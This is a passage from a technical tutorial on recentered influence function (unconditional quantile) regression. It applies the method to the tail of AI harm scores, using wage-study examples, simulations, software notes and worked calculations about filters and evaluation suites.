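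The team could have calculated 0.24 without a regression by dividing the difference in exceedance rates (0.3 − 0.1) by the density. RIF regression with a single yes-or-no covariate is equivalent to this calculation. Regression becomes useful when there are several covariates, such as language, topic and conversation length, and the team wants to estimate the effect of one with the others held fixed.

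The density is the weakest part of the calculation. A bandwidth of 0.10 gives a density of 1.0 and a coefficient of 0.20. A Gaussian kernel (which weights scores by a bell curve) with a bandwidth of 0.13 gives a density of about 0.88 and a coefficient of 0.23. The density can change the size of the coefficient but not its sign, and testing whether the effect is zero doesn't require it.

Twenty scores are also too few to check the answer by reweighting the sample. Raising the multi-turn share to just 51 percent moves the sample quantile from 0.52 to 0.60, the next score up, and it is still 0.60 at a share of 60 percent. RIF regression smooths over such gaps by using the density, which is sensible if the underlying distribution is smooth. With several hundred outputs, the gaps between neighboring scores are usually much smaller, so reweighting and RIF regression should agree more closely.

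### What the coefficient estimates

The coefficient can be read as a change in the quantile because of the first theorem in Firpo and colleagues' paper. Let F_X be the current distribution of the covariates and G_X another distribution, for example one with more multi-turn prompts. Move the covariates a small fraction t of the way from F_X toward G_X, and suppose that the distribution of scores for given covariates stays the same. The theorem says that the statistic changes at the rate

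∂ν/∂t at t = 0 = ∫ E[RIF(Y; ν) | X = x] d(G_X − F_X)(x).

The formula averages the RIF at each value of the covariates, weights each average by how much more or less common that value becomes, and adds up the results.

The proof starts from the definition of the influence function, which implies that a small step toward a new distribution of scores changes the statistic at a rate equal to the average RIF under the new distribution minus the average under the old one. Both distributions are mixtures of the same conditional distributions of scores given x, with weights G_X in the new one and F_X in the old one. The average RIF at each value of x is therefore the same under both, so the overall averages differ only because the weights differ.

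For a yes-or-no covariate, the formula reduces to

dq_τ/dp = (Pr[Y > q_τ | X = 1] − Pr[Y > q_τ | X = 0]) / f(q_τ),

where p is the share with X = 1. This is the share effect, or unconditional quantile partial effect. For a continuous covariate, such as the length of a conversation, the corresponding quantity is the average slope of E[RIF | X = x], which gives the effect of lengthening every conversation slightly.

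The condition on the scores is that multi-turn prompts must be just as harmful, on average and in their tail, after they become more common as they were before. This can easily fail. If multi-turn use grows because more people are trying to wear down the model's refusals, the new multi-turn prompts will score higher than the old ones and the coefficient will understate the rise. In their 2007 working paper, Firpo and colleagues satisfy the condition by assuming that unobserved influences on the outcome are independent of the covariates. They call this assumption "highly restrictive" for many economic questions, and give the example of schooling and wages, since ability may affect both. Testers in an AI evaluation can come closer to meeting the condition by writing the same request in single-turn and multi-turn form.

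### Why the RIF averages correctly and conditional quantiles do not

Researchers ordinarily relate a quantile to covariates with conditional quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. It models the quantile among observations that share the same covariates. In the example, the conditional 80th percentiles are 0.33 for single-turn prompts and 0.60 for multi-turn prompts. Their average is 0.465, while the overall 80th percentile is 0.52. The average RIFs for the two groups are 0.40 and 0.64, which average to the overall 0.52.

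Means behave well because of the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average. Alejo, Galvao and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Quantile Partial Effects via Conditional Quantile Regression*, note that quantiles have no such law. The RIF gets around this by expressing the quantile as a mean, so that the law applies:

q_τ = E[RIF(Y; q_τ)] = E[E[RIF(Y; q_τ) | X]].

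Conditional quantiles don't average to the overall quantile because the overall quantile falls at a different rank in each group. A score of 0.52 is the 90th percentile of the single-turn scores and the 70th percentile of the multi-turn scores. The 80th percentile is 0.33 for single-turn scores and 0.60 for multi-turn scores, so a change at either point need not affect how many outputs cross 0.52.

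Firpo and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous covariates. The effect on an overall quantile is a weighted average of effects on conditional quantiles, each taken at the rank where the overall quantile falls among observations with the same covariates. Alejo and colleagues show that the weights are the distribution of covariates among observations whose outcome equals the overall quantile. In a safety evaluation, the effect of conversation length on the 95th percentile would therefore depend on the kinds of prompt whose outputs score near it. If nearly all of those prompts were about weapons, the effect would come almost entirely from them.

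The two methods can still give similar answers. If a covariate shifts every score by the same amount, both estimate that amount at every quantile. Harm scores can't all shift equally, because they are capped at 1. The answers are also close when covariates explain little of the outcome, since the overall quantile then has nearly the same rank in every group. In the 2007 working paper's birthweight example, which uses 198,377 births, the estimated effect of the baby being a boy at the 10th percentile was 64 grams in the unconditional regression and 68 grams in the conditional one.

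Even there, the conditional quantile is poorly suited to a question about a fixed danger level. Doctors classify babies under 2,500 grams as having low birthweight. The working paper reports a 10th percentile of 2,183 grams for babies of Black mothers who smoked and had not finished high school, and 2,880 grams for babies of white college-educated mothers who did not smoke. A conditional regression at the 10th percentile mixes effects on babies well below the threshold with effects on babies well above it. A prompt's topic probably explains more of the variation in harm scores than these covariates explain of the variation in birthweight, so the two methods are likely to differ more in a safety evaluation.

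### Three ways to estimate the regression

Firpo and colleagues propose three estimators that use the same quantile and density and differ only in how they model Pr[Y > q_τ | X = x], the probability of exceeding the quantile.

| Estimator | Model for the probability of exceeding q_τ | Consistent when |
|---|---|---|
| RIF-OLS | Linear in the covariates | The probability really is linear in them |
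| RIF-Logit | Logistic curve | The logistic form is correct |
| RIF-NP | Flexible polynomial | Under general conditions, as the polynomial grows with the sample |

RIF-OLS, the most popular choice according to Alejo and colleagues, is ordinary least squares on the two-valued outcome. RIF-Logit fits a logistic regression to the indicator 1{Y > q_τ}, computes the average effect of the covariate on the predicted probability, and divides by the density. RIF-NP follows the same steps but uses a flexible curve instead of the logistic regression.

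With one yes-or-no covariate, the choice of regression model makes no difference. A logistic regression on the twenty scores also predicts probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so it also gives 0.24. The choice also makes no difference when all covariates are categorical and the model has a separate term for every combination of them, as long as every combination has enough outputs.

The choice matters more for a covariate like the number of turns. The chance of exceeding the 95th percentile might stay near zero for the first five turns and then rise steeply. A straight line could then predict negative probabilities for the early turns, and its slope could differ from the true average slope. The 2007 paper shows that the RIF regression is generally not linear even when the outcome itself is a linear function of the covariates plus noise.

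Alejo and colleagues see a practical risk here, because few researchers have an intuition for how covariates should affect the average of an influence function. They instead estimate conditional quantile regressions at many quantiles, select for each observation the regression that matches the overall quantile, and average the coefficients among observations near the overall quantile. This lets a researcher model the outcome directly, but it assumes the conditional quantiles are linear in the covariates. Their result covers continuous covariates, so it does not directly apply to an intervention indicator.

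For most safety evaluations, it is reasonable to run both RIF-OLS and RIF-Logit and investigate any large difference between their estimates. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since both models could use the same wrong set of covariates.

### Union membership and wages

The original application shows how far conditional and unconditional results can differ. Firpo and colleagues used data on 266,956 US men from the Current Population Survey, a government household survey, for 1983 to 1985. The outcome was the log hourly wage, and the covariates were union status, race, marital status, six levels of education and nine levels of work experience. The table gives the coefficients on union status.

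| Percentile of log wages | Unconditional quantile regression | Conditional quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.195 | 0.288 |
| 50th | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| 90th | −0.135 | 0.088 |

The standard errors are all between 0.002 and 0.004, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. An ordinary regression for the mean gives 0.179. In the unconditional column, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of union members raises the 10th percentile of wages by about 0.2 percent and the median by about 0.3 percent, and lowers the 90th percentile by a little over 0.1 percent. Across 19 percentiles, the unconditional effect climbs from about 0.1 at the 5th to about 0.4 at the 35th, then falls to below −0.2 at the 95th. The conditional effect declines almost steadily from 0.3 to just above zero and never becomes negative.

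Firpo and colleagues explain the change of sign by two effects of unions. Among workers with the same education, experience and other characteristics, unions compress wages, raising low ones more than high ones. The declining conditional coefficients reflect this within-group effect. The between-group effect is that union members earn more on average than comparable workers outside unions. At the bottom of the wage distribution, both effects raise wages. At the top, compression lowers wages by more than the average union premium raises them.

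A wage near the overall 90th percentile is far up in the distribution for workers with little schooling. A union may raise this group's 90th percentile substantially and still leave nearly everyone in the group below the overall 90th percentile, which therefore hardly changes. Workers with more education and experience are much more common near the top. When Firpo and colleagues let the union effect vary between groups, the conditional estimates for these skilled workers were often negative. The simpler conditional model averages them with the positive effects for everyone else, giving an estimate of 0.088.

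The three estimators gave very similar results in this application, even though the nonparametric version used up to 432 parameters. The density estimate needed more care because many workers earned exactly $5 or $10 an hour. According to the 2007 paper, these spikes made the estimates erratic around the 15th to 25th percentiles when the bandwidth was small, even with a sample of 266,956. A wider bandwidth fixed the problem there and changed little elsewhere. Judges that favor round scores would create similar spikes in harm data.

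In the working paper, Firpo and colleagues also tested how well the linear approximation holds for larger changes. Using union status as the only covariate, they predicted wage quantiles for unionization rates up to ten percentage points above or below the actual 26.2 percent, then reweighted the sample to each rate and recomputed the quantiles directly. The predictions were very close to the recomputed quantiles. This supports using the coefficient for moderate changes in a large sample with a fairly smooth outcome, but it provides little evidence about going from no union members to all union members, which is the kind of change a developer makes by switching an intervention on for every user.

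Interpreting the coefficients as causal requires a separate assumption, that union membership is unrelated to unobserved influences on wages. Firpo and colleagues make this assumption, citing earlier research that found it causes only small biases. They also point out that their estimates imply falling unionization should have narrowed inequality at the bottom and widened it at the top, as happened in the US. Other changes in the labor market could have produced the same pattern, so the match is weak evidence for the size of the union effect.

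### The same mistake with prompt categories

A safety team might run a conditional quantile regression of harm scores on an intervention indicator, controlling for prompt category. The team would make the corresponding error if it read the coefficient at the 95th percentile as the intervention's effect on the 95th percentile of the model's harm scores overall.

Suppose 90 percent of prompts are ordinary and 10 percent are dangerous. Before the intervention, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 for ordinary prompts and from 0 to 1 for dangerous ones. The overall 95th percentile is 0.50, because no ordinary prompt scores that high and half of the dangerous ones score higher. The intervention then changes the scores as follows.

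| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile, ordinary prompts | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 95th percentile, dangerous prompts | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Median, dangerous prompts | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 95th percentile, all prompts | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The intervention lowers the 95th percentile in both categories, so the conditional coefficient is negative, between −0.09 and −0.05. But the overall 95th percentile rises by 0.10 because it depends on the middle of the dangerous category, where scores went up. The conditional regression at the 95th percentile doesn't measure that part of the distribution. An unconditional regression would give a positive coefficient, because more outputs exceed the overall quantile with the intervention than without it.

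Subtracting the two overall quantiles would also have found the increase, so RIF regression is worth using here only if the team needs to adjust for covariates, for example because the treated and untreated outputs come from different mixes of prompts. Conditional quantiles are the right measure when a limit applies to each category separately. For example, if a developer has promised that the worst 5 percent of answers to medical questions will not get worse, the relevant measure is the 95th percentile of harm scores within medical prompts.

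### Software

Any statistics program can run the regression once the user has computed the quantile and the density, but several packages automate these steps. Rios-Avila's Stata module *RIF* (2018, last revised in August 2021) can be installed with `ssc install rif`. It includes `rifvar()`, which creates the RIF as a new variable, and `rifhdreg`, which creates the RIF, runs the linear regression, and can absorb large sets of fixed effects, such as a separate intercept for every prompt template. It also includes `uqreg`, which fits the logit version.

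*Package {rifreg}* (Gallusser and Meier, 2025) documents version 1.1.0 of an R package that computes the RIF and runs the linear regression for quantiles and several other statistics. The package includes a tenth of the original union data (26,695 men), so new users can practice on a known example. For Python, *pyrifreg* (Yasenov, 2025) provides a similar tool.

Users should check the default bandwidth and standard errors. Rios-Avila's commands use a Gaussian kernel and Silverman's rule of thumb for the bandwidth, while the older Stata command by Firpo and colleagues uses a different default bandwidth, so the two give slightly different coefficients on the same data. By default, both `rifhdreg` and the R package compute standard errors as if the RIF were known data, although the quantile and the density are estimates. Rios-Avila recommends the bootstrap for quantiles, redrawing the sample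 many times and repeating every step, including the density estimate, each time.

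## Why the standard regression does not measure switching an intervention on

Suppose a safety team runs 700 prompts through a model with and without a new filter, pools the 1,400 harm scores, and regresses the RIF of the 95th percentile on an indicator that equals 1 for filtered outputs. The coefficient estimates the share effect, which is how the 95th percentile responds to a slight increase in the filter's coverage. A developer deciding whether to turn the filter on for every user needs the quantile effect, which is the change in the 95th percentile when the filter goes from off to on. The two effects can differ by a factor of two or more, even in a perfectly randomized test.

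### What the coefficient estimates

Let F₁ and F₀ be the distributions of treated and untreated scores, and let p be the treated share of the pooled data. The pooled quantile q_τ solves

pF₁(q_τ) + (1 − p)F₀(q_τ) = τ.

Differentiating this equation with respect to p, as Firpo and colleagues do, gives the same formula for the coefficient as in the multi-turn example, a difference in exceedance rates divided by a density:

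dq_τ/dp = ([1 − F₁(q_τ)] − [1 − F₀(q_τ)]) / f(q_τ),

where f = pf₁ + (1 − p)f₀ is the pooled density.

The pooled quantile and the pooled density both depend on p, so the same two models give different coefficients when the proportion of treated outputs in the data changes.

Ordinary regression does not have this problem. The pooled mean is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and its derivative with respect to p is μ₁ − μ₀ for any p. For a mean, the effect of treating one more percent of outputs is therefore always a hundredth of the effect of treating all of them, so researchers are used to reading a coefficient on an indicator as the effect of switching from 0 to 1. In their 2007 working paper, Firpo and colleagues describe a remainder term, which is the error when the influence function is used to predict the effect of a large change. The remainder is zero for the mean. For a quantile, it is negligible for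 small changes but generally grows as the old and new distributions get further apart.

Rios-Avila warns against reading the coefficient on a categorical variable as a change from 0 to 1, because this implies a jump from nobody in the category to everybody and may introduce a large bias. He uses modest changes instead. For example, women make up 47.6 percent of his sample of Swiss workers, and he reports the predicted effect on wage inequality of raising that share to 57.6 percent.

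In an AI evaluation, p often reflects only the test design. If both versions of a model answer every prompt once, p is 0.5, even if no user has the filter yet. If the team collected nine untreated outputs for every treated one, p would be 0.1 and the coefficient would be different, even though neither model had changed.

### A worked example

Let y be the harm score and u = 1 − y its distance from the maximum score of 1. Suppose the exceedance rate, the share of outputs that score above y, is u² without the intervention and u⁴ with it. At a score of 0.5, the intervention lowers this rate from 1/4 to 1/16. It lowers the mean score from 1/3 to 1/5.

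The 95th percentile is the score that 5 percent of outputs exceed. Without the intervention, u² = 0.05 gives u = 0.224 and a 95th percentile of 0.776. With the intervention, u⁴ = 0.05 gives u = 0.473 and a 95th percentile of 0.527. The quantile effect is 0.527 − 0.776 = −0.249.

The pooled 95th percentile solves (1 − p)u² + pu⁴ = 0.05, a quadratic equation in u². With p = 0.5, the solution is u² = 0.0916, so the pooled 95th percentile is 1 − u = 0.697. The untreated exceedance rate there is 0.0916, and the treated rate is its square, 0.0084. The pooled density at that point is (1 − p) · 2u + p · 4u³ = 0.358, so the coefficient is (0.0084 − 0.0916)/0.358 = −0.232. The table repeats the calculation for three treated shares.

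| Treated share p | Pooled 95th percentile | Untreated exceedance rate | Treated exceedance rate | Pooled density | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.428 | −0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.697 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.358 | −0.232 |
| 0.9 | 0.568 | 0.187 | 0.035 | 0.377 | −0.403 |

The coefficient more than triples between the first row and the last, while the quantile effect stays at −0.249. Most of the increase comes from the exceedance rates. When few outputs are treated, the pooled 95th percentile is close to the untreated one and only 5.5 percent of untreated outputs lie above it, so replacing an untreated output with a treated one rarely removes a high score. When most outputs are treated, the pooled percentile is much lower and nearly 19 percent of untreated outputs exceed it, so each replacement is more likely to remove a high score.

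These are exact population values, so a larger sample would not bring the coefficient closer to −0.249. Randomizing the intervention would not help either, because the example has no confounding.

### How the share effect adds up to the quantile effect

The share effect is the slope of the pooled quantile as p rises. Adding up the slope over every treated share from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

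∫₀¹ (dq_τ/dp) dp = q_τ(p = 1) − q_τ(p = 0).

The right side is the quantile effect. In the example, the share effect is −0.106 at p = 0, −0.153 at 0.25, −0.232 at 0.5, −0.350 at 0.75 and −0.410 at 1. Simpson's rule, which approximates an integral from evenly spaced values, gives −0.249 for these five.

The quantile effect is the average of the share effect over all treated shares, and a balanced test measures the share effect at the midpoint. The midpoint value approximates the average well if the share effect changes at a fairly steady rate as the treated share rises. That is why the balanced coefficient of −0.232 is within 7 percent of the quantile effect here.

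The regression coefficient can be much further off when an intervention works very well. Suppose untreated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and treated scores evenly from 0 to 0.2. The 95th percentile falls from 0.95 to 0.19, a quantile effect of −0.76. In balanced data, the pooled 95th percentile is 0.90, because the 10 percent of untreated outputs above 0.90 make up 5 percent of the pool. No treated output scores that high, and the pooled density there is 0.5, so the coefficient is (0 − 0.10)/0.5 = −0.20, about a quarter of the quantile effect. With 90 percent of outputs treated, the coefficient would be −5, even though switching an intervention on cannot lower a percentile by more than 1 when harm scores run from 0 to 1.

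Untreated outputs make up most of the pooled tail until almost none are left. Applying the intervention to 90 percent of outputs lowers the 95th percentile from 0.95 to 0.50, and applying it to the last 10 percent lowers it by a further 0.31.

Without covariates, the coefficient still has the right sign. The pooled quantile lies between the treated and untreated quantiles. If the treated quantile is lower, the share of outputs above the pooled quantile is less than 1 − τ in the treated group and more than 1 − τ in the untreated group, so the coefficient is negative. If the treated quantile is higher, the coefficient is positive, and it is zero only if the two quantiles are equal. A team can therefore use the standard regression to test whether an intervention changes a quantile, but not to measure by how much.

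### What simulations show

Borgen and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with an intervention that raises every treated person's outcome by 4, so the quantile effect is 4 at every quantile. Outcomes without treatment follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. When a random third of the 20,000 simulated people receive the treatment, the overall mean rises by 1.33, a third of 4. But the 5th percentile of the whole population rises by only 0.8, while the 95th rises by 2.0.

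The two tails respond differently because the treatment changes who is in them. Before treatment, about a third of the people at any point in the distribution are due to be treated. Afterwards, treated people make up about 75 percent of those between the 95th and 96th percentiles, and their arrival raises the 95th percentile. At the bottom, almost all treated people leave the lowest 5 percent, but the untreated majority stay where they were, which keeps the 5th percentile low.

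A researcher who looked only at the overall distribution might conclude that the treatment works better for people with high outcomes, although it has the same effect on everyone. A safety team could similarly misjudge whether a filter works better on the worst outputs.

Borgen and colleagues then ran the regression itself on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, with treated shares from 10 to 90 percent. In the simplest scenario, the treatment adds 1 to a normally distributed outcome with a standard deviation of 1. The slope of the coefficients across quantiles reverses as the treated share changes. The formula gives these values:

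| Treated share | Coefficient at 5th percentile | Coefficient at 95th percentile | Quantile effect at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 0.50 | 1 |

The paper's text reverses the two slopes, with coefficients that fall across the distribution when 10 percent are treated and rise when 90 percent are. This appears to be a slip, since it contradicts both the formula and the paper's first simulation, where a minority were treated and the top of the distribution moved more than the bottom.

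In another scenario, the treatment effect grows with a person's rank. With 10 or 25 percent treated, the coefficients again rise across the distribution, but much more steeply than the true effects. With 75 or 90 percent treated, they rise and then fall. So when few people are treated, rising coefficients could reflect either a uniform effect or one that grows toward the top.

The coefficients also depend on the shape of the outcome distribution. Borgen and colleagues repeated the uniform-effect scenario with a right-skewed outcome, where most values are low and a long tail extends upward. The coefficients changed fundamentally and differed from the quantile effects, especially in the bottom third of the distribution. Harm scores are often right-skewed because most outputs are harmless.

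### When the difference is small

The gap between the share and quantile effects is smaller when the treatment has a smaller effect. Borgen and colleagues varied how much of the outcome's variance the treatment explained, from 0.2 to about 10 percent, with a tenth of the population treated. The two were mostly indistinguishable when the treatment explained less than 1 percent of the variance. In a balanced test with equal spread in both groups, a treatment that explains 1 percent of the variance moves the group means about a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

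Qwen-3.5-4B's 95th percentile rises from 0.824 to 0.867 after safety alignment, a change small enough that the regression coefficient stays close to the quantile effect of 0.043. Linear interpolation between the percentiles that Entesari and Fazlyab report gives a coefficient of 0.047 when 10 percent of outputs come from the aligned model, 0.043 when half do and 0.040 when 90 percent do. All four numbers would lead to the same conclusion, and their differences are probably well within sampling error.

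However, the 1 percent figure should not serve as a general rule. It comes from simulations that shifted every treated outcome by the same amount. The variance that an indicator explains depends only on the difference between the group means, and an intervention can change the tail a lot without changing the mean. Suppose untreated scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 and treated scores evenly from 0 to 1. Both means are 0.5, so the intervention explains none of the variance. But the 95th percentile rises from 0.59 to 0.95, a quantile effect of 0.36. With a tenth of outputs treated, the coefficient is only 0.085.

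Evidence from real data is mixed. Borgen and colleagues revisited a sociological debate over whether motherhood lowers wages more for high earners or low earners. Several studies had used unconditional quantile regression to compare mothers with childless women at different wage levels, a comparison that concerns quantile effects. In the reanalysis of 3,313 white women in the US, observed repeatedly between 1979 and 2010, both methods gave the same pattern. Each additional child lowered wages by about 15 percent at the 5th percentile and by less than 5 percent at the median and above, except at the very top, where the effect grew again. Borgen and colleagues attribute the agreement to the fact that motherhood accounts for little of the overall variation in wages.

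The choice of method mattered in Borgen and colleagues' other two examples. The two methods gave opposite patterns across the distribution for the achievement gap between children from high socioeconomic backgrounds and other children. They also gave markedly different estimates of the effect of past unemployment on time in the current job, a heavily right-skewed outcome, at the top of the distribution. Borgen and colleagues gave only three examples and chose these two to show that the methods can diverge, so we can't infer from them how often published results would change.

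Rios-Avila's Swiss wage data on 1,434 workers allow another comparison, with the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of log wages as the outcome. Both regressions control for education, experience, job tenure, age and marital status. The standard regression gives a coefficient of 0.044 for being female. Calculating the RIF separately for women and men, which targets the difference between the groups, gives 0.071. The bootstrap standard errors are about 0.07, so the estimates are not distinguishable from zero or from each other. For the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that uses the whole distribution, the two approaches agree closely (3.50 and 3.45 on a scale of 0 to 100).

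### Calculating the RIF within each group

The solution is to calculate a separate RIF for each group. The RIF for treated outputs uses the treated quantile q₁ and the treated density f₁ at q₁. The RIF for untreated outputs uses the untreated quantile q₀ and the untreated density f₀ at q₀. The analyst then stacks the two sets of RIF values and regresses them on the treatment indicator.

A RIF averages to the quantile of its own distribution, so the treated average is q₁ and the untreated average is q₀. The regression coefficient is therefore q₁ − q₀, the difference between the two sample quantiles. If a group has n outputs with no tied scores, and n times the quantile level is not a whole number, the group's average differs from its quantile by less than 1/n divided by the density.

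For the twenty invented scores, the 80th percentiles of the single-turn and multi-turn groups are 0.33 and 0.60, so the coefficient with group-specific RIFs is 0.27. The pooled RIF gave 0.24 with one bandwidth and 0.20 with another. The bandwidth doesn't affect the group-specific coefficient, because the density drops out of each group's mean RIF.

Rios-Avila's Stata command does this with the option `over()`, as in `rifhdreg score i.treated, over(treated) rif(q(95))` for a 95th percentile. A conditional quantile regression on the indicator alone also gives the difference between the sample quantiles. The problems with conditional quantile regression arise only when the model includes other covariates.

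Without covariates, then, the corrected method gives the same estimate as subtracting one sample quantile from the other. A team that wants only this number doesn't need a RIF, but the RIF values are useful for estimating its uncertainty. The variance of the RIF, which is τ(1 − τ)/f² for a quantile, is also the large-sample variance of the sample quantile multiplied by the sample size. With n₁ treated and n₀ untreated outputs, all independent, the standard error of the quantile effect is

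√[τ(1 − τ)/(n₁f₁²) + τ(1 − τ)/(n₀f₀²)].

In the worked example, the densities at the two 95th percentiles are 0.423 and 0.447. With 700 outputs per group, the standard error is 0.027, so a team would typically estimate the effect of −0.249 to within about 0.05. The standard error formula treats the densities as known and the outputs as independent, and neither is true when both models answer the same prompts. In Rios-Avila's comparison of women's and men's wages at the 90th percentile, the bootstrap standard error (0.050) is a third larger than the regression standard error (0.038).

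The other use of RIF regression is to estimate how each group's quantile responds to a change in the mix of prompts, which subtracting two sample quantiles cannot show. This requires a separate regression on prompt characteristics within each group. Suppose the coefficient on multi-turn prompts is 0.30 for the untreated model and 0.10 for the treated one. A rise of ten percentage points in multi-turn use would then raise the 95th percentile by about 0.03 without the intervention and 0.01 with it, so the intervention would lower that percentile by about 0.02 more than it does now.

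Adding covariates to the standard pooled regression does not make it measure the effect of switching the intervention on. If both models answer the same prompts the same number of times, the treatment indicator is uncorrelated with every characteristic of the prompts. Controlling for these characteristics in a linear regression therefore leaves the coefficient on the indicator unchanged, so it is still the share effect at p = 0.5.

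### When treated and untreated outputs are not comparable

A difference between sample quantiles measures the quantile effect only if the treated and untreated outputs come from comparable requests. In a live system, a developer might apply a filter to 90 percent of conversations with new accounts and 20 percent of those with established ones. If new accounts send riskier requests, the filtered outputs could have a higher 95th percentile of harm scores than the unfiltered outputs, even though the filter works.

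Firpo (2007), in *Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of Quantile Treatment Effects*, solved this problem by weighting. The method first estimates the propensity score p(x), the probability that an output with characteristics x is treated. It then weights treated outputs by 1/p(x) and untreated outputs by 1/(1 − p(x)), and takes the difference between the two groups' weighted quantiles. In the example, a filtered output from an established account counts five times, because only one in five such conversations has the filter, and an unfiltered output from a new account counts ten times.

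The method assumes that the recorded characteristics account for every systematic difference between the groups, and that every kind of request has some chance of being treated and some chance of being untreated. It would fail if moderators switched the filter on after noticing something suspicious that the data do not record. When both models answer every prompt once, the propensity score is 0.5 for every response, so all the weights are equal and the result is again the difference between the sample quantiles.

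*Identification and Estimation of Distributional Impacts of Interventions Using Changes in Inequality* (Firpo and Pinto, 2016) extends the approach from quantiles to inequality measures. An earlier working paper with the same title (Firpo, 2010) defines three comparisons.

- The overall effect compares everyone treated with no one treated.
- The effect on the treated makes the same comparison only for the people who actually received the treatment.
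- The current effect compares the population as it is now with the same population if no one were treated.

For a quantile, the overall effect is the quantile effect. The current effect measures how much a partly deployed filter has achieved so far. In the worked example, treating 10 percent of outputs lowers the 95th percentile from 0.776 to 0.765, a current effect of −0.011. Borgen and colleagues note that researchers can partly recover the current effect by multiplying the standard coefficient by the treated share. This gives −0.012 in the example, which is close, but with 90 percent treated it gives −0.363 when the true figure is −0.208.

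Firpo (2010) tested the weighting method on a Brazilian job-training program that randomized applicants within classes but admitted different proportions from each. Pooling the classes without weights would have mixed the effect of training with differences between the classes. A filter that reaches different shares of traffic in different countries would create the same problem. In Monte Carlo exercises, Firpo found that weighting did almost as well as more cumbersome methods on bias, variance and coverage, even in small samples. Rios-Avila combines these weights with group-specific RIFs, so a team can adjust for differences in the probability of treatment and include covariates in the same regression.

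Weighting is awkward if the intervention is not simply on or off, or if the analysis needs a separate intercept for each of thousands of prompt templates. Borgen and colleagues proposed residualized quantile regression for these cases in 2026. The method first regresses the treatment on the control variables by ordinary least squares. The residual, which is the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict, is then the only explanatory variable in a quantile regression of the outcome. A team could use this to study the strictness of a filter or the number of safety-training steps.

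Their simulations and three applications to real data indicate that the estimates are approximately unbiased and similar to those of existing methods, and that the calculation is much faster. This evidence is less conclusive than a general proof. The first step removes the relationship between the controls and the average level of treatment, but a quantile regression can also be sensitive to other features of the treatment's distribution. Firpo's weighting has a firmer theoretical basis for an on-or-off intervention with a modest number of controls.

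### When the share effect is the right answer

Some decisions concern a small change in coverage. Suppose a filter that costs money to run covers 10 percent of traffic, and the developer is considering 12 percent. In the worked example, the share effect at p = 0.1 predicts a change of 0.02 × (−0.122) = −0.0024 in the 95th percentile of all outputs. The exact change is −0.0025. For an extension to 20 percent, the predicted change is −0.012 and the exact change is −0.013. At 100 percent coverage, the predicted change is −0.110 and the exact change is −0.238, so the approximation misses more than half of the reduction.

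The treated share in the data has to match the treated share in deployment. A balanced test would give a coefficient of −0.232, which predicts nearly twice the true change for a filter that now covers 10 percent of traffic. The team can correct this by giving the treated outputs a total weight of 0.1 and the untreated outputs a total weight of 0.9 before calculating the pooled quantile and density. It can also skip the RIF and compare the 95th percentile of the weighted scores when the treated share is 10 percent and when it is 12 percent. This direct calculation works for changes of any size, although for small ones the percentile can jump between neighboring scores, as it did with the twenty invented scores.

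As with the growth in multi-turn prompts, the additional traffic also has to resemble the traffic in the comparison. If the next 2 percent of traffic to get the filter comes from users the developer has flagged as risky, the developer needs an estimate for those users.

A small change can also be a slight adjustment to a continuous setting, such as a filter's strictness. Martínez-Iriarte, Montes-Rojas and Sun (2023), in *Unconditional Effects of General Policy Interventions*, point out that such a change need not add the same amount everywhere. A cigarette tax, for example, may reduce consumption proportionally, which lowers both its average and its spread. In their analysis of wages, raising everyone's education had a positive and fairly similar effect across quantiles, while the effect of increasing the spread of education declined toward the top and could more than offset the gain from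 raising it. Likewise, tightening a filter by the same amount for all users could change the tail of harm scores differently from tightening it in proportion to its current strictness, even if average strictness rises equally.

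## Prompts that are not a random sample

An evaluation suite is rarely a random sample of what users send. Its designers choose prompts that probe known dangers, so it usually contains many more attempts at misuse than ordinary traffic. The effect of this depends on the comparison. If both versions of a model answer the same prompts, the prompts cannot explain a difference between them, but the difference may not carry over to real use. If a developer compares logs from before and after a deployment, the scores can shift because users ask different things, even if the model behaves as before. If the suite consists of prompts that an earlier model failed, that model's tail looks worse than it is, and its successor looks better by comparison.

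### A fair comparison on the wrong mix

Suppose a model receives ordinary prompts and adversarial ones, which try to provoke a harmful answer. As before, let u = 1 − y be the distance of a harm score y from the maximum. The share of outputs that score above y is u⁴ for ordinary prompts and u² for adversarial ones.

A suite with equal numbers of adversarial and non-adversarial prompts has a 95th percentile harm score of 0.697, the same as the half-treated data in the earlier example. If only 5 percent of real prompts are adversarial, the same model's 95th percentile on real prompts is 0.548, found by solving 0.05u² + 0.95u⁴ = 0.05, where u is one minus the score.

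The two tails also contain different mixes of prompts. Adversarial prompts produce 92 percent of the outputs above the 95th percentile in the suite, but only 20 percent of those in real use. An intervention that works only on adversarial prompts will therefore look much better in the suite than in real use. Suppose it lowers the exceedance rate for adversarial prompts from u² to u³ and does not change the rate for ordinary prompts.

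| Prompt mix | 95th percentile before | 95th percentile after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% adversarial (suite) | 0.697 | 0.586 | −0.111 |
| 5% adversarial (real use) | 0.548 | 0.534 | −0.014 |

Both changes are correct, unconfounded quantile effects, but the effect in real use is about an eighth of the effect in the suite. The suite's mix of prompts may still suit a decision about determined attackers, but the team has to adjust it for a decision about general users.

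### Suites built from an earlier model's failures

Some suites overrepresent difficult prompts because their authors chose them by looking at a model's answers. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are one example. In the GPT-5 system card (a developer's public report on a model's tests), OpenAI explains that recent models had become nearly perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set was no longer useful for measuring progress. The company therefore introduced a harder set of conversations based on production data. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

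This is a sensible way to find out whether known weaknesses remain, but it can bias a comparison between models in two ways.

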